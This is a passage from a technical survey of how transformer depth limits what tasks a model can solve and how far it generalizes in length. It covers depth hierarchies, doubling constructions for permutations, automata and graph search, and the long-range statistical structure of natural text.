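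Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 strings for each number of blocks in each of four length ranges, and randomly chose where the blocks change. They trained on 800 of the strings with 201 to 250 symbols and used the other 200 to tune the width and learning rate. Training stopped after 25 passes over the data, or earlier if the model got all 200 tuning strings right. The test strings had 251 to 400 symbols, and an answer counted as correct only if the prediction was right at every position. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with bold marking the largest number of blocks that each depth should be able to handle.

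| Blocks | 1 layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 22 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 11 | 51 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 37 | **100** | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 49 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
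| 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 52 | 75 | **95** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 29 | 66 | **95** | 99 | 98 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 49 | 77 | **96** | 96 | 98 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 46 | 31 | **96** | 89 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 21 | 30 | 27 | **62** |

For shallow models, accuracy falls sharply at the boundary. A one-layer model gets every string with three blocks right but only 22% of those with four, and a two-layer model drops from 100% to 51% at its boundary. Every model with up to nine layers reaches at least 95% accuracy on the largest number of blocks that the theory allows.

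Deeper models follow the predicted boundary less closely. With one block too many, five layers still reach 75% and seven layers reach 77%. This is consistent with the theorem, which says only that some string of some length must cause an error. Ten layers reach only 62% on 12 blocks, although they can express the task, so training probably failed to find a good solution. On 11 blocks, eight layers do worse than seven. Yang and colleagues suggest that width, the variety of the data and the training dynamics of deep models may also matter.

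### Position codes and precision

Most language models do use position codes. Yang and colleagues extend the theorem to three common kinds: the sinusoidal codes of the original transformer; RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position; and ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance. To do this, they add a third symbol, e, to the task, which can appear anywhere and which the model must ignore. In the proof, they insert the same number of e's after every a and b, choosing that number so that periodic codes are identical at all of these letters. The codes then carry no information about the blocks. They also assume that the angles repeat exactly after some number of positions, which isn't true of the usual settings.

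Yang and colleagues left position codes out of the experiments because they expected models with such codes to fail only on extremely long inputs. The sharp boundary in the table is therefore not evidence about ordinary language models on inputs of ordinary length.

Precision also matters. No number of levels is enough to compute parity (whether a count is odd or even) in C-RASP, but earlier transformer constructions compute it with two to four layers. The two-layer construction, for example, must distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n at every length n, which is impossible when values are rounded to a fixed number of bits.

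A model that also rounds the sums inside attention is weaker still. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that it corresponds to a part of C-RASP that can compare a count with a constant but can't subtract one count from another, so it can't decide whether a string has more a's than b's. It can still recognize alternating blocks, because the program for that only checks whether counts reach 1. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) reports that even the order in which hardware carries out its operations can affect what a model computes.

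### Four proofs that depth matters

The first depth hierarchy of this kind was for unique-hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that every added layer lets such a model solve a task it couldn't solve with fewer layers. The task is to decide whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k a's in a row after all c's are deleted. For example, the string bacca becomes baa, which contains two a's in a row.

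In the first layer, each *a* can attend to the nearest earlier symbol that isn't a *c*. If that symbol is also an *a*, the model has found a run of two. Each layer after that can extend the run by one, except the last, which checks whether any position found a long enough run. This takes *k* layers, and by the theorem, *k* − 1 are not enough. The proof assumes that each head reads a single position, so it doesn't cover softmax heads, which can take averages and therefore count.

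Two other results use softmax: Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem about function composition, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's result that following k hops takes about log k layers. The next table compares all four.

| Task | Attention | Needs an unproved conjecture? | Same weights at every length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k a's in a row | Unique-hard | No | Yes |
| Composing functions | Softmax | No | No |
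| Following k hops | Softmax | Yes | No |
| Alternating blocks | Softmax, with rounding | No | Yes |

Each added layer lets a model handle one more block in the alternating-block task, but roughly twice as many hops in the hop task. For graph search, Ma and Sojoudi likewise prove that the distance a model can look ahead grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Why the same weights should work at every length

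The function-composition and hop results allow different weights for each input length, so they show how large a model has to be for a given length. They are less informative about a model trained on short inputs and then run on longer ones, because its weights stay the same. Training on short inputs might find weights that are right at every length, but only if such weights exist. Otherwise, the trained model must fail on some longer input.

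Some theory and experiments support this connection. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes guarantees that an idealized learner, trained on longer and longer strings, eventually settles on a solution that works at every length if the task has a C-RASP program. In experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers reliably handled strings much longer than those in training when the pattern had a C-RASP program, but accuracy collapsed just beyond the training length when it did not.

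However, the required training length can be very long. For programs with one level of nesting, we can calculate a training length that guarantees success at every length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no general method can do this for programs with two or more levels, even when given the maximum size of the program.

The proof uses the fact that a program of depth 2 can check whether the number of x's times the number of y's equals the number of z's. For any system of whole-number equations, one can therefore write a program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equations have a solution. A method for calculating a sufficient training length would let us determine whether a solution exists by testing every string up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations, so no such method exists.

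If the model also rounds the sums inside attention, a sufficient training length can be calculated. This length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some programs do require strings that long.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) is the broadest test of C-RASP so far. It compares seven theories of what transformers can do, and C-RASP agreed best with the experiments on small transformers. C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome for 16 of 19 tasks when training and test inputs had the same size, and for 13 of 16 when the test inputs were up to eight times as large. These predictions concern whether a task has a C-RASP program of any depth, so the comparison doesn't test the depth hierarchy.

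C-RASP makes one wrong prediction that is important for language models. It predicts that looking up a single earlier item, as in the induction heads task, should be hard, but small transformers learned to do this and succeeded on longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the mistake to C-RASP's counts, which weight positions equally and so can't focus on one position based on its content. They prove that for some lookups with m-bit keys, one softmax head of width proportional to m is enough, while a C-RASP program must have size at least about $2^m/m$. For 20 bits, that is over 50,000, ignoring constant factors. Translating a transformer into C-RASP preserves its depth but can turn a small model into a very large program.

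## How many layers an input of a given length needs

Each additional alternating block requires one more layer, but many tasks need far less extra depth as their inputs grow. If every layer joins neighbouring partial results in pairs, L layers can cover about 2ᴸ items, so 20 layers can cover about a million.

### Joining partial results in pairs

Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and someone makes eight swaps. Like the circuit described earlier, a transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. In this table, "1↔2" means that the cups in positions 1 and 2 change places.

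| Swaps | 1↔2, 2↔3 | 3↔4, 4↔5 | 1↔2, 1↔3 | 2↔5, 3↔4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | BCADE | ABDEC | CABDE | AEDCB |
| Round 2 | BCDEA | | CEDBA | |
| Round 3 | DAECB | | | |

Each entry shows the order a group of swaps would produce from cups that start as ABCDE. It also works as a rule for rearranging any other starting order. CEDBA, for example, means "take the third, fifth, fourth, second and first cup". Applying this rule to BCDEA gives DAECB, the final order.

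The method works because swaps are associative, meaning they can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in sequence. The rules also stay small. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so seven bits can store the effect of a million swaps.

The earlier pointer list works in a similar way. This table extends it to eight hops:

| Fact about | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
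| A | F | C | B | H |
| F | C | H | A | B |
| C | H | B | F | A |
| B | A | F | H | C |

After two rounds, A's position holds B, four hops away. In the third round, A's position reads B's four-hop entry, which is H, so eight hops take three rounds.

In the cup task, the next partial result is always a known distance away, so an attention head can find it from the position codes. But in the pointer task, its location depends on the previous lookup, so the head has to search for a name.

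A decoder can track the cups despite its causal mask, because each position only has to read from earlier ones. Each position can store the combined effect of the latest two swaps after one round, the latest four after two rounds, and the latest eight after three.

### Shortcuts to automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, apply this method to every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves to a new state after each symbol it reads. The cups are an automaton with 120 states, one for each order. Each symbol has a table that lists the next state for each current state, and joining two symbols means combining their tables.

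"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any automaton on n symbols with depth proportional to log n and width proportional to the number of states. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than n. To exclude trivial shortcuts, it also requires the width to grow no faster than a polynomial in n. Otherwise, each of √n layers could look up the combined effect of √n symbols in an enormous table.

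Some automata need only a fixed depth. Krohn and Rhodes proved that every automaton can be broken down into simple components. Liu and colleagues show that if every component is a memory cell or a counter that returns to zero after a fixed number of steps, the required depth depends on the number of states but not on n. The automaton that tracks the cups contains another kind of component, so a fixed depth is not enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

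*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) restates this distinction in terms of computer code. A fixed depth is enough if each line either gives a variable a new value, as in x = 4, or changes a wrap-around counter by a fixed amount, as in x = x + 5. If lines can also swap two variables, depth must grow with the program's length, under the same conjecture. The fixed-depth result assumes an idealized form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions, with about log n bits of precision.

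Liu and colleagues tested whether transformers learn shortcuts by training models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of that length. Automata in which the order of the symbols matters, such as the cups, needed more layers. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

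The learned shortcuts also failed on unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences. On the odd-or-even task, it also dropped on strings of the usual length with an unusual number of ones, probably because the model counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd, which fails for counts it rarely saw in training.

### Following k hops

By the formula of Sanford and colleagues, k hops take ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so eight hops take five. One head per layer and a fixed width are enough.

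Their proof that the depth has to grow with log k depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which is about networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds. Each computer has too little memory for the whole input. According to the conjecture, the computers need a number of rounds proportional to log V to distinguish one cycle of V nodes from two cycles of V/2 nodes each. The earlier list of facts shows why this seems hard. It contains two cycles, one through A, F, C, H and B and one through D, G and E, but each fact on its own looks the same as it would in a single cycle of eight.

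Sanford and colleagues show that such a network can simulate a small transformer using a fixed number of rounds per layer. Some computers store tokens, others each compute the score for one pair of tokens, and others pass on and add up the results. A transformer that solved the task with too few layers would therefore give the network a method that the conjecture rules out. The argument applies when k grows as a power of n, up to √n, and the product of heads and width stays well below k.

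The models in the experiments had two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters. The inputs had 100 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four symbols, and each model had to handle 0 to 16 hops. Models with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16. The formula allows slightly more hops because it rounds down. For example, four layers should be enough for up to 7 hops. The models' attention patterns also resembled the lookups in the proof.

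Transformers can use fewer layers because any position can read directly from any earlier one. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs at least k layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to n/k⁶. Similar limits apply to several substitutes for full attention that require less computation.

### From a number of layers to an input size

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the automaton construction by Liu and colleagues leaves out residual connections and requires unusual position codes. Their own construction avoids both simplifications and gives the earlier formula of 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for regular languages.

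Each doubling takes four layers instead of one because the model has to find the preceding block, join the two results, and clear away the old ones. The model can clear them only by subtracting them, because of the residual connection.

This version needs different weights for different lengths. A second version, which uses the same weights at every length, repeats the same eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine more. It needs more layers than the first because each round must compute which positions still hold a block.

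They also study graph connectivity. A pointer leads to a single place, but a path can continue through any of a node's neighbours. For a graph with V nodes, the model uses this procedure:

1. For every pair of nodes (i, j), record whether i is the same as j or links directly to it.
2. For every triple (i, k, j), check whether the model has recorded a path from i to k and another from k to j.
3. For every pair (i, j), record a path if this check succeeded for at least one k.
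4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each repetition doubles the length of the paths covered.

Steps 2 and 3 take one layer each. Step 2 needs a separate position for every triple, so the input includes V³ padding tokens, which are blank tokens that give the model extra positions for computation. Another 18 layers identify which pair or triple each position represents, record the direct links, and output the answer. The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ V⌉ layers. Some heads use a causal mask and others don't, so this is not an ordinary decoder.

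The formulas give these input sizes:

| Layers | Regular languages | Regular languages, same weights at every length | Graph connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 tokens | 4 tokens | 128 nodes |
| 80 | 262,144 tokens | 256 tokens | about 2.1 billion nodes |

For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal give input lengths of 107 tokens for a 32-layer model and about 440,000 tokens for an 80-layer model, but they leave out the rounding in ⌈log₂ n⌉. With the rounding, these lengths need 33 and 81 layers, one more than each model has.

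The padding makes the graph figures much less practical than they look. A graph with 128 nodes needs about 2.1 million padding tokens, twice as many as fit in an input of 1,048,576 tokens. An input of that size can hold the padding for a graph of at most 101 nodes, and 32 layers are already enough for such a graph. A graph with 2.1 billion nodes would need about 10²⁸ padding tokens.

Someone could build a model to handle any of these sizes, but another construction might handle larger ones with the same number of layers. For example, a layer could join three permutations at a time instead of two, which would cover a million permutations in 13 rounds instead of 20. If the permutations come from a set of 60, this would increase the size of the layer's table from 3,600 entries to 216,000.

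For the same reason, log n layers are not necessary if the width can grow. If the tables can grow as a power of n, each layer can join more items as n increases, so the number of layers can grow slightly more slowly than log n. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* rules out only a fixed depth for regular languages, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, although *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes it as proving that they require log n layers.

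### How far trained models get with permutations

Merrill and Sabharwal tested their predictions on a version of the cup task. Each token was one of the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. At every token, the model had to output the combined effect of all the permutations so far. They trained two series of models on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. Models in the first series all had a width of 512, and their depth ranged from 6 to 24 layers in steps of three. Models in the second all had 6 layers, with a width of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024.

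For each shape, they trained several models and recorded the furthest position at which any of them was still at least 95% accurate. If n is this position, the results for depth follow

$$L=4.8\log_2 n-15.8$$

with R² = 0.93. Doubling the length therefore takes about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in the construction. The next table compares the lengths from this fit with those that the construction guarantees.

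| Layers | Guaranteed length | Length from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 18 | 8 | 132 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |

At 24 layers, the trained models handled sequences about 20 times as long as the formula guarantees, which confirms that the formula doesn't give a maximum length. The two lengths are not fully comparable, because the guarantee covers every regular language without errors, while the experiment used one task and allowed 5% errors. If both trends continued, the guaranteed length would match the trained models' length only at 109 layers and 67 million tokens.

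Extra width helped much less. For the models with six layers, the fit is

$$n=7.2\log_2 d-41.7$$

with R² = 0.98. Each doubling of the width d adds only about seven tokens, so a model with a width of 1,024 handles about 30. Six layers with a width of 1,024 have about as many weights as 24 layers with a width of 512. With the same number of weights, the deeper model handles sequences about ten times as long.

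Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that width has to grow exponentially with length. Their experiments fit this, but they tested only four widths, and the longest sequence these models handled was about 30 tokens. Their theorem requires only that width grow faster than any polynomial.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for evidence that Pythia and GPT-2 models arrive at their answers by doubling. They trained the models on sequences of 100 permutations. They then changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model, and restored the original vectors for the beginning of the sequence at one layer. If this also restored the original answer, the restored vectors contained the information that the model needed. By this test, the information about the first permutation moved forward in jumps that grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Doubling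 would produce this pattern, since it combines the first permutation into a block of two, then four, then eight.

Some of the models used a variation in which they first determined whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the exact order by a process similar to doubling. These models usually did worse on long sequences. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model tracked the order one step at a time. They caution that their tests can rule out a method but can't prove that a model uses the exact method they describe.

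Other experiments with permutations were less successful. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, trained two-layer models on sequences of up to 16 permutations. The models solved sequences of up to 6 permutations but did no better than chance on sequences of 12 or more, even after eight times as much training.

Larger models can fail too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained transformers with 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 assignments, some of which swapped variables. The models did not fully learn the task even at these lengths.

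One possible reason is that the training text for these larger models gave only the final values of the variables, while Merrill and Sabharwal supplied the correct answer after every permutation. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate answers during training, transformers often failed to learn to track permutations, although a recurrent network still succeeded. The experiments with an answer at every token therefore show what depth makes possible under favourable conditions.

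### Looking ahead in a graph

Doubling can also help a model choose its next move in a search. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with L ≥ 3 layers can look ahead

$$1+2^{L-3}$$

steps. At each node, the model checks whether it can reach the target within that many steps by moving to an unvisited child. If several children qualify, it picks the one with the lowest number. If none do, it continues with ordinary depth-first search.

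The first layer stores the two ends of each edge together, and the second collects the direct neighbours of each end. Each later layer doubles the distance covered, except the last, which chooses the move.

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 20 | 131,073 |

This construction doesn't need V³ padding tokens, because each edge's position stores a whole set of reachable nodes. The set takes at least one coordinate per node, so the width has to grow in proportion to V. The attention is also unmasked, as in an encoder.

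Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily lead to a shorter route, because the five-layer model treats a child one step from the target and a child four steps away as equally good. Ma and Sojoudi therefore don't claim that the search becomes exponentially faster in the worst case. Their proof that training finds the right weights covers only the two-layer model, which doesn't look ahead.

Small transformers can learn a similar method from examples. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained six-layer encoders to name the next node on a path to a target. The inputs had 128 tokens, enough for graphs with up to 41 nodes. With training examples that made simple tricks useless, the model found the right node almost every time. Its attention patterns suggested that each node's position stores a set of reachable nodes and merges it with other sets, so the set can double in size at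 every layer.

Performance depended heavily on the choice of training examples. In ordinary random graphs, the target is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on these did poorly when the target was farther away. Larger graphs were also harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve this. The theory doesn't predict this difficulty, since a few more layers should be enough for a much larger graph.

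### Problems that need more than logarithmic depth

Logarithmic depth is enough for a wide range of problems if the input includes enough padding. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that these include every problem in NL, a class whose hardest problems include connectivity with one-way links. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) extends this to all context-free languages, which are patterns with nested parts, such as correctly matched brackets of several kinds, resolving a question Merrill and Sabharwal had left open. The padding can be very large, but some types of grammar need less.

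This result applies when the designer knows the grammar in advance. If the grammar is part of the input, the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal list other P-complete problems, such as computing the output of a given circuit and deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent.

Transformers with logarithmic depth can't solve any P-complete problem at every input length unless NC = P. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of log n. Most researchers expect that some problems in P can't be sped up this much. If they are right, even (log₂ n)² layers, or about 400 for a million tokens, would be too few for a P-complete problem.

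Doubling fails on such problems when the partial results become too large. Any number of swaps on five cups amounts to one of 120 rearrangements. But suppose a program has 100 bits of memory, and a layer has to summarize the second half of the program before the result of the first half is available. In general, the summary has to give an outcome for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents of the memory. Running the program one step at a time only requires storing the current 100 bits.

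## What a model learns when the data hold more structure than it can represent

A transformer with too few layers for a task still gives an answer. Training reduces its average error, so the model tends towards the best approximation its layers allow.

Suppose each text in a collection gives the position of a lamp's switch (up or down, equally often), the wiring (normal in 99 texts out of 100, otherwise reversed), and whether the lamp is on. Up means on with normal wiring and off with reversed wiring, so the rule combines three facts. A model that can only combine facts in pairs can relate the lamp to the switch or to the wiring, but the wiring alone doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. The model does best by predicting from the switch as if the wiring were normal, with 99% probability. It is then wrong about every lamp with reversed wiring and right about all the others. If both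 kinds of wiring were equally common, the best pairwise approximation would give on and off equal probability.

### Four-token interactions in a controlled test

Rende and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose structure they knew exactly. They generated 25,600 sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten symbols, using a formula in which every term combines four tokens. They then trained simplified networks with one, two and three layers to predict hidden tokens. These networks can combine up to two, three and five tokens, respectively.

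For comparison, separate models trained to fit the coefficients of each order directly gave the lowest possible loss for that order. The one-layer network ended at the loss of the best two-token approximation, the two-layer network ended at that of the best three-token approximation, and the three-layer network recovered the source.

The three-layer network learned the simpler approximations first. Its loss levelled off at the best two-token value, then at the best three-token value, and then fell to the minimum. All three layers were trainable from the start, but the last layer changed first, during the two-token plateau. The middle layer followed, and the first layer began to change only near the end.

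The two-layer case explains this order. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The last layer's weights multiply the tokens directly through the residual connection, so they affect the output from the start. The first layer's sums reach the output only after the network squares them and multiplies them by the last layer's weights, so the effect of a first-layer weight is proportional to both a last-layer weight and one of these sums. Both are close to zero at the start, so the first layer barely changes until the last layer has begun to learn. If the data have only pairwise structure, the first layer's weights shrink to zero. They can grow if the data contain three-token correlations that the pairwise fit leaves unexplained.

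### Copies of real text without the higher orders

Nobody knows the true interactions in natural text, so Rende and colleagues made copies of it that keep interactions only up to a chosen order:

1. They trained one of the simplified networks on real text. Its number of layers limits the order it can learn.
2. They took real passages, hid one token at a time, and let the network propose a replacement. A standard sampling rule, Metropolis–Hastings, accepted or rejected each proposal, so the passages drifted towards text that the network rates as probable.
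3. They repeated this for 20 sweeps through each passage.

The low-order copies are barely readable. A children's story that had passed through a two-layer network contained the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

They then trained an ordinary four-block encoder, similar to BERT, on 64-token passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. During training, they measured its loss on the copies. For about the first 20 passes over the data, the loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60 passes, the loss stopped falling on the low-order copies but kept falling on the high-order ones. The encoder therefore learned low-order interactions before higher-order ones.

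A second test used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models, in passages of 128 tokens:

| Highest order kept in the copy | When the encoder's loss levelled off |
|---|---|
| 3 | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer decoder trained to predict the next token also learned the low orders first.

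The orders in the table are approximate. The researchers added layer normalization to stabilize training of the networks that made the copies, and the formula for the highest order doesn't account for it. The paper's appendix also gives a different formula, which would give the three copies orders of 3, 5 and 7. The copies started from real passages, so traces of higher orders may remain after the 20 sweeps.

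The curves show when a model learns each order, but not the limit of a deep model on long text. The encoder had four blocks throughout, and its loss on the richest copies was still falling when training ended, so it may not have reached the limit set by its depth. The passages were also short. The order formula doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, since a two-layer encoder can compute parity, which has the highest possible order.

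### How far dependence reaches in long text

Whether a depth limit matters in practice depends on the structure in long text. Researchers measure this structure with mutual information, the number of bits of information that one part of a text provides about another.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the mutual information between pairs of characters. In a large collection of web pages, it fell steeply over the first five to ten characters and then very slowly, roughly as $r^{-0.12}$, where $r$ is the distance between the characters. At that rate, a tenfold increase in distance removes only about a quarter of the information. In Wikipedia articles, the mutual information was lower and appeared to fall faster beyond about 1,000 characters. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports a similar slow decline across natural languages,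 from about 2 bits at distance 1 to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at distance 512.

Measurements on pairs of tokens miss any structure that takes three or more tokens to detect. For example, if both kinds of wiring were equally common, neither the switch alone nor the wiring alone would help predict the lamp. Other studies therefore compare whole passages. They use a language model to calculate how many bits it takes to encode a passage with and without the text before it. The difference estimates how much information the passage shares with that text.

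Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, did this for old books and Wikipedia articles, and found that the shared information grows as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurements to documents of 131,008 tokens. They used 500 historical books, 500 scientific documents, and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. If both passages have length w, the shared information grows as

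$$I(w)\propto w^{\beta}$$

with β between 0.60 and 0.66 for books and between 0.56 and 0.63 for scientific documents. Doubling both passages therefore multiplies the shared information by about 1.5.

Each doubling of the context saves some bits per token, but 17–23% fewer than the doubling before it. Lufkin and colleagues still found some saving at every length they measured. Computer code and formal proofs followed a different pattern. In code, the saving from each doubling stayed about the same up to roughly 1,000 bytes, then began to shrink.

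The order of distant text carries information beyond the topic its words reveal. When Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the nearest chunk, the shared information grew more slowly, and shuffling the smallest chunks reduced it most. Some of this reduction may have occurred because the models had trained only on text in its normal order.

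### Why long reach doesn't prove a need for many layers

One of the four models, Qwen3.5-9B, uses full attention in only eight of its 32 layers. Its curves have the same shape as those of the other models, so a fixed and fairly small number of layers can benefit from text tens of thousands of tokens away. However, this method can't detect structure that all four models miss, so it doesn't rule out patterns in long text that would take more layers to use.

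Distant tokens can share a lot of information even when a model needs only the previous token to predict the next one. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues describe a source that picks one token at random and repeats it forever. A model only has to copy the previous token, yet any two tokens share all their information, however far apart they are. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 15.6 bits, far more than in real text.

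They prefer to compare passages because this avoids the mistake. The two halves of the repeated sequence also share only 15.6 bits, whatever their length. But passages that share a lot of information may still need few layers. Suppose the second half of a text repeats a random first half word for word. The shared information then grows in proportion to the length, faster than in real text, but one attention layer can still predict the second half by copying each token from a fixed distance back.

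A model can't use information about the past that it hasn't stored, so the information that passages share sets a minimum for its memory. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues prove that the stored state must grow at least as fast as the information shared between the two halves of the text. A transformer with full attention meets this condition without extra layers or width, because it stores keys and values for every token. A recurrent model keeps a summary of fixed size, so the model has to be larger for longer texts.

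Their experiments fit this account. On book passages of 4,096 tokens, a GPT-2 transformer with 125 million parameters and a recurrent Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well near the beginning, but GPT-2 did better later. A Mamba model with 790 million parameters started ahead of a GPT-2 model with 355 million, but its lead had disappeared by the end.

Distant text can also help a model estimate something that stays the same throughout a document, such as its topic or style. Every token adds a little evidence, and one attention layer can average this evidence. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which uncertainty falls slowly because the reader is still working out the grammar behind the text. Scheibner and colleagues doubt that a fixed topic explains everything, because for some kinds of text the remaining uncertainty would have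 to be less than half a bit per character. The shuffling experiment also suggests that the order of distant text matters.

### Dependence that comes from a hidden tree

Slow decay can also arise from nested structure. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies an artificial language in which a hidden symbol splits into two, each of those splits again, and so on down to the visible tokens. Neighbouring tokens often share a parent, while tokens far apart share an ancestor only near the top of the tree.

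If every symbol can split in m different ways, the typical correlation between tokens falls by a factor of m with each level up to their common ancestor. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the distance r, so the correlation falls roughly as $r^{-\log_2 m}$. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) gives the same explanation for the slow decay of mutual information in similar languages.

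A tree of this kind is shallow even when the text is long. It needs 10 levels for 1,024 tokens and 20 levels for 1,048,576. Even if every level required its own layer, most large open models would have enough layers for a million tokens.

Too little training data can produce the same kind of approximation as too little depth. Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers to predict the last of eight tokens in a language with m = 8. As they increased the training set, the loss fell in steps, and at each step the model began to use a larger part of the tree. The correlation between tokens weakens eightfold with each level, while the noise in a training set shrinks only with the square root of its size, so each further level takes 8² = 64 times as much data. All the models had the same depth, so differences in depth didn't cause the steps.

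Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, apply this idea to real text. They predict how quickly the loss falls with more training data by measuring how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context. The predictions closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories and WikiText. The theory assumes that once a model has enough data to use context up to a given distance, it quickly learns the structure within that distance. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, in which case depth would also matter.

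The same sequence appears during a single training run. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) reports that transformers learn the levels of a hidden tree one after another. At each stage, their predictions approach those of an algorithm that uses only part of the tree's correlations.

### When nesting needs layers

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct decoders for grammars with a fixed number of levels, D, in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*. A grammar with three levels might build a sentence from clauses, clauses from phrases, and phrases from words. The decoder works upwards from the words. In each layer, attention collects the parts of a unit, and the feed-forward network looks up which unit they form. After D layers, another 5D + 7 feed-forward layers work out which words can come next.

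The number of layers thus grows with the nesting depth, while the longest sentence can grow exponentially with that depth. An earlier construction needed layers in proportion to sentence length. But the new one is practical only for simple grammars, because its width grows with the number of different tree shapes, which can be enormous in real language. Its attention weights also depend only on position.

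The construction proves that D layers are enough, but not that they are necessary. The cup task suggests that the number of layers must grow at least somewhat with D. One can write a grammar in which each symbol stands for a rearrangement of five cups and expands into two symbols whose rearrangements have the same combined effect. With D levels, the grammar generates lists of $2^D$ rearrangements that together return the cups to their original order. To predict the last rearrangement, a model must compute the combined effect of all the others. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers can do this for every D, unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the list.

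Parentheses are also nested, but two layers can handle them. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, study strings with several types of brackets, nested at most D deep. One of their constructions uses D + 1 layers, each of which matches the innermost remaining brackets and sets them aside, much as the grammar construction works upwards from the words.

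Their other construction takes a shortcut. The first layer counts how many brackets are open at each position:

| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | { | } |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets open after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

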